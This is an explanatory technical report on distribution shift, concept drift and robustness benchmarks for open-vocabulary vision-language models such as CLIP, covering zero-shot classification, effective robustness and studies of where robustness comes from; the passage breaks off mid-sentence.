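# Distribution shift and concept drift in open-vocabulary vision-language models

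## How open-vocabulary models work and what can change around them

An open-vocabulary vision-language model recognises objects in images by names the user supplies at the moment of use. Given a photograph and the words "fox", "dog" and "cat", it picks the name that fits best. The user can switch to "forklift" and "pallet" without retraining the model. Older recognition systems have their categories built in. *Towards Open Vocabulary Learning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, points out that COCO, a dataset widely used to compare object detectors, has only 80 categories, while ordinary scenes often contain more kinds of object than that.

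All learned recognition systems are vulnerable to differences between the data they were trained on and the data they are used on, such as photographs taken at night or images from a different hospital scanner. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and they have an established set of definitions for it in systems with fixed categories. In open-vocabulary models, the words can change as well as the images, and the people who label the test images have to decide what each word covers. It helps to follow one photograph through such a model before giving definitions.

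### From a photograph and a list of names to an answer

OpenAI released CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training) in January 2021. It has two neural networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes this kind of training. Each step computes the similarity of every image to every caption in a batch of N image-caption pairs, which gives an N × N table. It then adjusts both networks to raise the N similarities between images and their own captions and lower the rest. The training uses no category labels, only the pairing of images with captions.

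A model trained this way can classify photographs for a task without having learned from that task's labelled examples, which is what "zero-shot" means. The procedure comes from the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021):

1. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector, which the program rescales to length 1.
2. Each name on the list goes into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each of these sentences into a vector, again of length 1.
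3. The program computes the cosine similarity between the image vector and each text vector, a measure of how nearly they point in the same direction. For vectors of length 1 this is just the dot product: multiply matching entries and add up the results.
4. A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. If sₖ is the similarity for name k, its probability is pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ). The sum runs over every name on the list, and τ, the temperature, is a number that CLIP learns in training.
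5. The name with the highest probability is the answer.

Suppose the photograph shows a fox and the list has three names. With invented similarities and a temperature of 0.01, the calculation looks like this:

| Name | Cosine similarity | Similarity divided by τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox | 0.28 | 28 | 95.0% |
| dog | 0.25 | 25 | 4.7% |
| cat | 0.22 | 22 | 0.2% |

The gap between 0.28 and 0.25 is only 0.03, but dividing by the temperature of 0.01 increases it to 3, and the exponential turns that into a factor of about 20.

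If "fox" is removed from the list, the same photograph keeps its similarities to "dog" and "cat", but the softmax now gives "dog" 95.3 per cent. The wrong answer gets as much probability as the right one did before, because the softmax divides a total of 1 among whatever names are on the list. A high probability means that a name fits the image better than the other names do, but it may still fit poorly. A plain CLIP classifier cannot answer "none of these" unless the list includes a name for that option.

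The wording of category names also affects the model's predictions. An ordinary classifier learns one vector of weights per category from labelled examples. In CLIP the text vectors serve as these weights, as *Generative Models* notes, so rewording a name changes the classifier. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports that on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare names, and combining 80 templates added another 3.5. Some names also have two meanings. ImageNet has one category for construction cranes and another for the birds, and in a dataset of pets "boxer" is a breed of dog, though a text encoder without context may well place the word near athletes.

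### Boxes, masks and sentences

Open-vocabulary detectors make the same comparison for parts of an image. In the usual design, a detector proposes rectangular boxes that may contain an object, computes a vector for each box and compares it with the text vectors. It keeps the boxes that score above a threshold, so one name can match several boxes or none. Wu and colleagues credit OVR-CNN with introducing the task, using captions to connect image regions with words, and describe ViLD as the first detector to use what CLIP had learned.

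Formally, an open-vocabulary detector is trained on boxes labeled with a set of base classes, then tested on those classes plus novel ones. It may also learn from captions or borrow from a pretrained model such as CLIP, whose language covers far more words than the base classes do. "Novel" therefore means only that the category had no labeled boxes in training. (The older field of zero-shot learning was stricter and kept every annotation of the unseen categories out of training.) A detector that was never trained on a box around a fox may rest on a model that learned from thousands of captions mentioning foxes. This makes it hard to say which inputs are out-of-distribution for the detector, meaning unlike what it was trained on.

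Segmenters return masks, which show exactly which pixels belong to an object. In *Taming SAM3 in the Wild*, Pei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study SAM 3, a segmenter from Meta that takes short phrases as prompts. They write its operation as ŷ = f(x, e), where x is the image, e is the text vector of one prompt and ŷ is a yes or no for every pixel. The segmenter repeats this for each name on the list. Such a model uses the text vector to draw the mask directly, rather than first cutting the image into regions and then naming them.

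Other models answer in free text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on vision-language models, says they usually have a visual encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the visual vectors. The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer is the product p(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = Πᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, x), where each token's probability depends on the image x and the tokens before it. If asked what animal is in the picture, such a model may write "a red fox in tall grass". Unless the question includes a list of options, there is no vocabulary in the CLIP sense, and whoever grades the answer has to decide whether it counts as "fox".

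All of these kinds of system are in use in late 2026. CLIP is nearly six years old but is still used as a component. Almost all the earlier segmentation methods that Pei and colleagues compare with SAM 3 use it, often with a second vision model. General-purpose assistants that accept images form the other large group, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen families among them. Findings about CLIP apply most directly to systems that use its encoders and are a weaker guide to the assistants, because a language model sits between the image and the answer.

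### How benchmarks turn answers into scores

A benchmark pairs its test images with an answer key, which lists the labels, boxes or masks that count as correct. For classification, the usual score is accuracy, the share of images for which the model's top answer matches the key.

Predicted and annotated masks rarely match exactly, so segmentation benchmarks measure their overlap using intersection-over-union (IoU), which is the shared area divided by the combined area. If annotators marked 100 pixels as fox, the model marked 80, and 60 pixels are in both regions, the combined area is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels and the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. Benchmarks usually compute IoU for each category across the whole test set, then average over categories to get the mean IoU. If the fox category scores 0.5 and the grass category 0.8, the mean is 0.65. Each category counts equally in that average, however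 few pixels it has.

Detection needs a score that penalises both false boxes and missed objects. Average precision does this by ranking the detector's boxes by confidence and measuring precision at each correct one. A box counts as correct if its IoU with an annotated box is high enough, often at least 0.5. Precision at any point in the ranking is the share of boxes so far that are correct. Suppose there are three annotated foxes and the detector returns four boxes, of which the first and third are correct. Precision is 1/1 at the first correct box and 2/3 at the second, and the missed fox contributes zero, so average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or about 0.56. Benchmarks differ in how they average, and most report the mean over all categories, written mAP.

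Suppose the second box, the first of the two errors, surrounds a toy fox. If the annotators' instructions had included toys, the key would contain four foxes, the first three boxes would all be correct, and average precision would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75. The detector's output is identical in both cases, so the 19-point difference comes only from whether the annotation guide includes toys.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

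The standard theory of shift describes a dataset by a joint distribution P(X, Y), which records how often each combination of input X and label Y occurs. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between training and use:

P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y)

The joint distribution factors in two ways, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, sorts shifts by which factor changes:

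P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a model trained on daylight photographs might be used on photographs taken at night. The images look different, but a person following the same instructions would still label a fox as a fox. Some authors call this data drift. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, uses that term for any change in P(X), whether or not the labels also change.

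Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the standard example. Doctors train a pneumonia detector in August on data in which 0.1 per cent of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5 per cent of patients. More people have pneumonia than in August, but it looks the same on an X-ray.

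Concept drift, also called concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X). The same input now gets a different label, or the same label with a different probability, so the relationship the model learned no longer holds. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls it the hardest type of shift for any learned model, because no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in how inputs relate to labels.

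Authors disagree about what counts as "concept drift". *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* requires P(X) to stay fixed while P(Y|X) changes, whereas *Frouros* allows P(X) to change too. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) count any change in the joint distribution, which includes a switch from day to night photographs, though they acknowledge that others use the term more narrowly. The broad usage is common among data-stream researchers, according to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) complain that the terminology is inconsistent. They propose "class drift" for a change in P(Y|X) and "covariate drift" for a change in P(X), adding "pure" when the other factor stays fixed. These terms are clearer, but papers on vision-language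 models have mostly kept the old ones.

Even the narrow formula covers two different kinds of event. In the pneumonia example, suppose a certain shadow appears on X-rays ten times as often in patients with the disease as in patients without it. When 0.1 per cent of patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the shadow about a 1 per cent chance of having it. When 5 per cent do, the chance is about 34 per cent. P(Y|X) has changed, even though the definition of pneumonia is the same and the shadow is still ten times as common in patients who have it. If a hospital adopts a new definition of the disease, P(Y|X) also changes, but the old labels are then wrong by the new standard. This second kind of event matters a great deal for open-vocabulary models, and the formula alone does not distinguish it from the first.

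Another gap in the classical definitions is that they mostly take the set of labels as given. Lipton and colleagues number the labels from 1 to k and require that every class in the test data also occur in training. Some frameworks relax this requirement. Webb and colleagues define "novel class appearance", where a label's probability goes from zero to something positive, and *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, lists "semantic shift", where the training and test labels have no overlap. Both definitions describe new kinds of thing appearing in the data, but in the fox example somebody deleted a word and nothing new appeared. CLIP learned from captions, so it is also unclear what its set of training labels would be.

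### A notation for images, words and rules

Two functions help distinguish these changes. The model's answer, f(x, V), depends on the image x and the vocabulary V, which is the list of names the model receives, including their exact wording. The annotators' rule, r(w, x), equals 1 if the word w applies to the image x under the dataset's instructions, and 0 otherwise. For detectors and segmenters, the same rule applies to regions of the image. Real annotators disagree, so a single rule is a useful idealisation.

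A test then has three ingredients: a distribution P(x) that supplies the images, a vocabulary V and a rule r. The model's accuracy on a classification test is the share of images for which r(f(x, V), x) = 1, provided the answer key records every name that the rule allows. Many keys record only one. Each ingredient can change while the other two stay the same:

| What changes | Example | Nearest classical term |
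|---|---|---|
| The images, P(x) | Foxes by night instead of by day | Covariate shift |
| The rule for the same word, r(w, x) | Toy foxes now count as "fox" | Concept drift |
| The word list, V | "Red fox" joins the list | None, if images and rule stay put |

New images cause problems at the first step of the procedure. Pei and colleagues describe how, in SAM 3, the vectors of unfamiliar-looking images move away from the text vector of the right name, lowering the average cosine similarity. Label shift also counts as a change in the images, because a test set with more foxes has a different P(x) but the same r. If the image determines whether the word applies, the base-rate effect from the pneumonia example does not arise, and "concept drift" can mean a changed rule in the rest of this report. The rule may differ between two datasets, or between two dates as word usage and the objects themselves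 change.

A new labelling rule r leaves the model's answers unchanged, since r does not appear in f(x, V), and changes only how they are scored. Pei and colleagues give the example of "mouse", which means a computer peripheral in one dataset and an animal in another. An unlabelled photograph of a desk cannot show which rule the annotators followed. With an open-vocabulary model, unlike a fixed classifier, a user who knows the rule can convey some of it by writing "computer mouse" instead of "mouse". This corrects a mismatch in r by editing V. The correction works only as well as the text encoder handles the longer phrase, and a rule such as "count toys, but only if larger than a hand" may not fit in a prompt.

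A new word list can change the model's answers even when the world and the annotators stay the same. If "red fox" is added to the original three names with an invented similarity of 0.29, the softmax gives it 72 per cent and "fox" 27 per cent, so the top answer switches from "fox" to "red fox". If the animal is a red fox, both names are correct under any sensible rule, and whether the switch counts as an error depends on which name is in the answer key.

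Images, class names and labelling instructions tend to change together. Moving from holiday photographs to satellite images brings an overhead viewpoint, a new list of land-cover names, and new instructions about, for example, whether a half-finished structure is a "building". The gap between a model's scores on two such datasets is the combined effect of all three changes. Isolating the effect of one requires an experiment that holds the other two fixed. This is difficult with public datasets because whoever collects new images usually has to recruit new annotators as well.

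## CLIP on altered versions of ImageNet

From 2019 onward, researchers published several test sets that reuse ImageNet's category names for new kinds of pictures. The images change a lot, but the category names and the labelling rule mostly stay the same. Classifiers trained on ImageNet did badly on most of these test sets. CLIP did far better in 2021, and this result is the main reason open-vocabulary models have a reputation for robustness.

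### Two models with the same ImageNet score

CLIP's developers compared their best model with a ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Both classify 76.2 per cent of ImageNet's own test images correctly, although CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labels. On the altered test sets their scores come apart (accuracy in per cent):

| Test set | What is different about the pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
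|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Nothing, this is the ordinary test | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected by almost the same procedure | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-R (Rendition) | Cartoons, paintings, graffiti and other depictions | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects at odd angles and in unusual places | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
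| ImageNet-A (Adversarial) | Unedited photographs that fooled an ImageNet-trained network | 2.7 | 77.1 |

The 74-point gap on ImageNet-A exaggerates CLIP's advantage over the ResNet. The dataset contains only photographs that another ResNet had misclassified, so a ResNet was almost certain to score badly on it. The selection did not involve CLIP.

ImageNet-R differs from ImageNet partly in its labelling rule, as well as in its images. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (2023) describes ImageNet-R as containing renditions of ImageNet's categories, such as cartoons and graffiti. ImageNet's original annotators had instructions to reject paintings and drawings, so a painted banana counts as "banana" in ImageNet-R but would have been excluded from ImageNet. ImageNet-R also covers only 200 of the 1,000 categories. The shorter list of names makes the task easier, which helps to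 explain how CLIP could score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet. Comparing the two models on one test set is safer than comparing one model's scores across test sets.

CLIP might also have seen the test pictures during training, since its training images came from the internet. Its developers searched the training data for near-copies of images from 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2 per cent. Leaving those images out rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. ObjectNet's photographs could not have been in the training data, because they appeared after OpenAI had assembled it. So overlap with the test images does not explain the result, though CLIP had certainly seen many other sketches and cartoons.

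### Effective robustness

Models with unequal ImageNet scores are harder to compare, because a better classifier usually does better on altered pictures too. Since 2020, researchers have corrected for this with a measure called effective robustness. It rests on a regularity among ImageNet-trained models: if you know a model's accuracy on ImageNet, you can predict its accuracy on an altered test set quite well. The relation is close to a straight line once both accuracies are on a logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). This scale stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. The line is

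logit β(x) = a + b · logit(x)

where x is accuracy on ImageNet, β(x) is the accuracy to expect on the altered set, and a and b are constants fitted to the ImageNet-trained models. Effective robustness is whatever a model achieves beyond that expectation:

ρ = accuracy on the altered set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

ResNet-101 has the same ImageNet accuracy as CLIP, so its ObjectNet accuracy can be used to estimate the line's value, β(0.762) ≈ 0.326. CLIP's effective robustness on ObjectNet is therefore about 0.723 − 0.326 = 0.397, or roughly 40 percentage points. The same calculation gives only 5.8 points on ImageNetV2. Because a model's effective robustness depends on the altered test set, an average over several depends on which ones the researchers picked.

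The line is an empirical finding and is not guaranteed to appear. John Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that similar lines appear far beyond ImageNet, including for satellite images and wildlife photographs, but that the relation is weaker for some artificial corruptions and for one dataset of tissue slides. Effective robustness has little meaning where there is no clear line.

OpenAI's *CLIP*, the post that announced the model, reports that CLIP narrows the gap between accuracy on ordinary and altered images by up to 75 per cent. This figure comes from seven altered test sets, the five in the table and two made of video frames. Some of CLIP's advantage on the video sets came from using their category names directly. These categories are broader than ImageNet's, so to identify a "person", researchers had to pool an ImageNet classifier's scores for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba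 divers, whereas CLIP can be given the name "person". Using each dataset's own names instead of ImageNet's raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on one video set and 8.3 on the other, but by only 2.3 on ObjectNet and not at all on the remaining four. The large gains on sketches and renditions must therefore come from how CLIP handles the images.

### Training on ImageNet removes most of the advantage

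OpenAI suspected that ordinary classifiers "cheat" on benchmarks by learning only what helps on those benchmarks. To test this, the team adapted CLIP to ImageNet. They left the image encoder unchanged and replaced the text vectors with a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet's labelled training images.

CLIP's accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet, to 85.4 per cent, and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, which copies ImageNet's collection procedure. It fell on four other sets: by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. Average accuracy over the seven altered sets dropped slightly. Because the fitted line rises with ImageNet accuracy, a model that improves only on ImageNet loses effective robustness, and CLIP lost almost all of its own.

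The robustness advantage shrank gradually as CLIP's developers fitted classifiers to more labelled examples, from 1 to 128 per category. With 16 per category, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was already less robust. The developers did not know whether retraining the whole network would have the same effect, or whether CLIP's robustness came from its captions, its large and varied training set, or never having trained on ImageNet. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness* (2022) later attributed the robustness to the variety of the training images.

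CLIP did much worse on images unlike anything in its training data. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, its accuracy was 88 per cent. Humans reach 99.75 per cent, and even logistic regression on the raw pixels, a very simple classifier, beat CLIP. The developers searched the training images and found almost none that looked like MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to fix the underlying brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on a training set so broad that most test images resemble something in it.

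Results from larger models trained on open data fit this account. *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP* reports results for two models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images. The larger one scores 80.1 per cent on ImageNet, 92.1 on ImageNet-R and 68.9 on ImageNet Sketch, all above OpenAI's 2021 model. On ImageNet-A it scores 69.3 against the OpenAI model's 77.1, though it used lower-resolution images. The smaller one scores 72.9 per cent on MNIST, well below the OpenAI model, although it does better on ordinary photographs.

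### Is ImageNet an ordinary test for CLIP?

Effective robustness compares a model's performance on unusual data with its performance on ordinary data. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, ImageNet photographs are ordinary and sketches are unusual. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include drawings and product shots as well as holiday photographs, so sketches may be no more unusual for it than ImageNet photographs. Its ImageNet score could then understate its performance on data similar to its training data, and that alone would make its performance on sketches look surprisingly good.

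Zhouxing Shi and colleagues made this objection precise in 2023. They proposed predicting accuracy on altered data from several reference tests at once, chosen to cover the training data of every model in the comparison. With ImageNet and one test drawn from captioned web images, the prediction becomes

logit β(x₁, x₂) = a + b₁ · logit(x₁) + b₂ · logit(x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests. An ImageNet classifier tends to be strong on the first and weak on the second, and a CLIP-style model is relatively stronger on the second. When Shi and colleagues allowed for both, most of the apparent advantage of CLIP-style models went away.

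The objection undermines the idea that CLIP generalises from familiar to unfamiliar images better than other models do. CLIP's 60.2 per cent on sketches still stands, and it is still a better choice than the ResNet for sorting them. The correction is hard to apply to CLIP because it needs a reference test that represents the training data, and OpenAI never published that data. Researchers can apply it properly only to models trained on open collections such as LAION's, and have to assume that OpenAI's data was similar.

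### Backgrounds that mislead CLIP

The altered ImageNet sets are also biased in CLIP's favour because they were mostly designed around the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained networks, and a model trained on other data may have different ones. In 2024 Qizhou Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to look for CLIP's weaknesses. They sorted wildlife photographs of each species by background, ran a CLIP model on them, and kept two groups per species, a "common" group on a background where CLIP did well and a "counter" group on one where it did much worse. In the standard example, CLIP recognised about 98 per cent of polar bears on snow and 71 per cent of those on grass.

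The class names and labelling rule are the same for both groups, so this is almost purely covariate shift. CLIP models with other architectures and training data also did worse on the counter groups. ImageNet-trained classifiers had a much smaller drop, the reverse of the 2021 result. Larger models and better-curated training data reduced CLIP's drop but did not eliminate it.

Wang and colleagues used a CLIP model to choose the backgrounds in CounterAnimal, so that model's accuracy was guaranteed to drop, for the same reason that a ResNet was bound to fail on ImageNet-A. Other CLIP models share the weakness, which is more informative because it suggests that they learned similar associations between animals and places from web images. The comparison with ImageNet classifiers is harder to interpret, because backgrounds chosen to mislead those classifiers might well not have hurt CLIP. ImageNet-A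 and CounterAnimal together show that the ranking of two kinds of model can depend on which model's mistakes were used to build the test.

### Noise, blur and small movements

ImageNet-C digitally corrupts ImageNet's own test images with noise, blur, simulated weather and compression, whereas the test sets so far contain pictures as they were drawn or photographed. The original labels still apply, so nobody has to annotate the images again.

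CLIP's robustness to changes in style does not extend to image corruption. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, report that the CLIP model they tested scores 66.7 per cent on ImageNet, 74.3 per cent on ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons, and 46.8 per cent on ImageNet-C, which contains degraded photographs. One plausible reason is that people post and caption cartoons far more often than badly degraded photographs.

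Newer models that answer in free text also do worse on corrupted images. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applied corruptions to six general benchmarks of questions about pictures, charts and documents. The score of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 74.9 to 63.9 per cent. These tasks differ too much from ImageNet for a direct comparison with CLIP, since blur that leaves a dog recognisable can make the small print on a chart unreadable.

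Sun and colleagues also tested whether training a model to reason at length before it answers makes it more robust. Under corruption, it made little difference. They compared six reasoning models with their base models on questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly before the corruption. Afterwards, the two models were either both right or both wrong on an average of 91 per cent of these questions.

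Much milder changes can also alter an answer. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) asked models the same multiple-choice questions before and after shifting, cropping, rescaling or rotating images, or laying text over them. They tested many variants of each image, and at least one changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer for 37.6 per cent of images. A single variant changed the answer only 7.9 per cent of the time. Larger models were more accurate, but their answers were no more stable.

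Most of this instability does not show up in overall accuracy. When Wani and colleagues shifted the images, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right. A benchmark that reports only the overall score would show only a slight decline, even though more than 1,300 answers changed. Effective robustness has the same limitation, because it is calculated from overall scores.

### Models that trust the wrong cue

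CounterAnimal showed CLIP leaning on scenery. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, measured the same tendency in 40 open free-text models, using questions of the form "is there a [object]?". They erased an object from a photograph, left in place the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture. A model's reliance on context is the difference between the two error rates:

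R = error when the scene suggests the wrong answer − error on the control

Some models answer yes to almost any question, and without the control they would appear to rely heavily on context. Mohammad and Younis then predict a model's error in a new setting as its ordinary error plus R · d, where d is the share of questions where the cue points to the wrong answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that model A has an ordinary error of 5 per cent and a reliance of 0.4, while model B has 10 per cent and 0.1. If the cue never misleads, A is better. If it misleads on half the questions, A's predicted error is 5 + 20 = 25 per cent and B's is 10 + 5 = 15 per cent. B becomes better once d, the share of questions on which the cue misleads, passes one in six. The model with the better ordinary score may therefore do worse on altered data, whereas the straight-line trend for ImageNet classifiers would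 lead us to expect it to do better.

Real models behave this way too. Among 18 of them, the ranking by error on questions about random objects was almost unrelated to the ranking by how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested (a rank correlation of −0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings). When most questions about new images from two datasets were misleading, the model with the lowest ordinary error was wrong 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 18.8 per cent for the model chosen by the formula. On COCO the formula brought no clear gain, contrary to Mohammad and Younis's preregistered prediction, because nearly all the models handled COCO's misleading questions well. A model's reliance on scenery was also a poor guide to its reliance on text pasted into the image, so it would be a mistake to treat robustness to misleading cues as a single property.

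In Wani and colleagues' experiment, overlaying a box with a sentence such as "Answer is X" flipped 19.2 per cent of answers, compared with 6.4 per cent for a box of random characters and 4.3 per cent for an empty box. Most of the harm therefore comes from the model reading the sentence rather than from the box covering part of the picture. CLIP's descendants can read text, which helps with signs and documents but makes them vulnerable to such overlays.

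Sun and colleagues tested subtler distractions. Their Distract-Bench contains 506 questions, many of them mathematical, with an image edited to include something true, plausible and irrelevant. Human experts checked that the right answer had not changed. The table gives accuracy before and after corruption on the general benchmarks, and before and after distraction on Distract-Bench, in per cent:

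| Model | Corruption | Distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.0 → 60.7 | 80.0 → 73.7 |
| OpenVLThinker (reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B) | 74.1 → 61.8 | 82.2 → 69.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.9 → 63.9 | 84.8 → 83.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 79.9 → 66.1 | 85.0 → 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | – | 76.7 → 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | – | 81.6 → 78.1 |

OpenVLThinker and its base model both lose 12.3 points under corruption, but OpenVLThinker loses twice as much as its base model under distraction. All six reasoning models kept a smaller share of their accuracy under distraction than their base models did, and the irrelevant detail often appeared as a reasoning step in the wrong answers. Newer models did better than older ones from the same developer. GPT-5, released in 2025, has since been superseded, so its 3.5-point loss may overstate the problem for current systems. Many of the questions also require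 calculation, so the test differs from object recognition.

### Confidence fails separately from recognition

A user could tolerate some wrong answers if the model's confidence dropped along with its accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested this for CLIP with ViLU, a small network trained on ImageNet to estimate from CLIP's vectors whether an answer is wrong. They score such estimators by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

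| | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's accuracy | 66.7 | 74.3 | 46.8 |
| AUC of ViLU | 89.5 | 78.2 | 73.4 |
| AUC of MCM, which needs no training | 80.8 | 78.3 | 72.1 |

CLIP performs better on ImageNet-R, but ViLU's estimates of CLIP's reliability get worse. Zhou and colleagues show that ViLU gives cartoon lynxes high risk scores whether or not CLIP has recognised them. It seems to have learned what ImageNet photographs look like and to treat anything else as risky. Its nine-point lead over MCM, a simple score based on how well the image matches the class names, disappears on ImageNet-R and shrinks to about one point on ImageNet-C.

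Free-text models can stay confident when they are wrong. In Mohammad and Younis's tests, models misled by a sentence denying a visible object had a mean confidence of 0.86, compared with 0.94 on unedited items. Choosing a model by its confidence on such images could lead to an error rate more than 40 percentage points higher than the best candidate's.

Zhou and colleagues' own method keeps a running statistical description of CLIP's image vectors and updates it with unlabelled images from the new setting. It reaches an AUC of 90.5 on ImageNet-R and 86.3 on ImageNet-C. Part of this performance comes from using the new images, since an existing adaptation method that also uses them raises ViLU's AUC to 84.1 and 80.5. Such an estimator needs some images from a new setting before it can adjust, so the first few cartoons in a stream of photographs benefit least.

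## Retraining CLIP to find where its robustness comes from

OpenAI left open whether CLIP's robustness to the altered ImageNet sets came from its captions or from its large and varied training data. Researchers have since investigated this by training CLIP models from scratch, changing one thing about the training data at a time. They use public datasets. The two most important are LAION-400M, with about 400 million captioned images from web pages, and YFCC-15M, with about 15 million from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

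Four explanations compete, and each suggests its own experiment:

| Explanation | Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Language supervision | Learning from sentences makes a model more robust than learning from category labels | Train on the same images with and without captions |
| Diversity | Varied training images make a model robust, however it learns from them | Keep the method and change the source or mixture of images |
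| Train-test similarity | The training data already contained images much like the test images | Remove those images and retrain |
| Concept frequency | A model does well on the concepts it has many examples of | Compare accuracy on common, rare and absent concepts |

### The same images with and without captions

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) traced 463,622 ImageNet training photographs back to their original titles, descriptions and tags on Flickr. They used this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, to train a CLIP model on the captions and an ordinary classifier with the same kind of network on the category labels. If captions were the source of robustness, the CLIP model should have shown effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on altered images than its ImageNet accuracy predicted. But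 both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on most of the altered sets, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP. Starting from OpenAI's own trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. Even with the best captions, however, the CLIP model reached only 31.5 per cent on ImageNet and 2.7 per cent on sketches, so a small benefit from language would have been hard to detect.

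In the second experiment, Fang and colleagues took data that does make CLIP robust and removed most of the language. They first trained a network on the YFCC-15M images alone, using SimCLR, which teaches a network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. They then turned it into a classifier using the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It reached 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and averaged 18.8 per cent on the altered sets, against 37.9 and 19.9 for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness. The captions still supplied the classifier's labels, but only through word matching, without a text encoder.

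Fang and colleagues also ruled out several other causes. Contrastive training on ImageNet's images gave little or no effective robustness. In more than a hundred trials with different prompts, some wordings seemed to make CLIP more robust, but only by lowering its accuracy. Mixing its predictions with random guesses had the same effect. Earlier work had shown that training on a random fraction of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy without moving it off the trend line, which rules out dataset size alone as the cause. Fang and colleagues concluded that the choice of training images matters most. In their view, language helps indirectly, because captions let developers use varied images that nobody has sorted into categories.

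A later comparison found that captions clearly helped a model tell similar categories apart, which is a different ability from robustness. In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP and DINO, a method that uses only images, on the same 10 million pictures, then fitted a classifier to labelled images on top of each encoder. The two scored 53.0 and 53.5 per cent on ImageNetV2, but CLIP was far better at distinguishing car models (74.7 against 54.1 per cent) and bird species (52.3 against 43.0). The near-tie on ImageNetV2 is weak evidence about robustness, because fitting a classifier to ImageNet's labels removed most of CLIP's effective robustness in OpenAI's tests, and ImageNetV2 is only a mild shift.

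### Which images, and in what mixture

To test how the source of the images affects robustness, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models on six web sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each, in *Quality Not Quantity*. No source was best on every test. Images from the stock agency Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while RedCaps, collected from Reddit, gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet's household objects. The source made no difference on ImageNetV2.

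Mixing data sources gave intermediate robustness instead of combining the sources' strengths. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION had a trend line between those of models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone. Training on all 30 million pairs gave much the same line. Nguyen and colleagues got the same result by averaging the outputs of two separately trained models, so joint training seems to have added little beyond averaging.

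They explain this with a simplified mathematical model of two categories. Each dataset has a direction θ along which the categories differ, plus random noise. A linear classifier learns the direction of its training data, and two test sets have directions θ₁ and θ₂. When the accuracies are put on a scale much like the logit, classifiers trained on the same source fall on a line with
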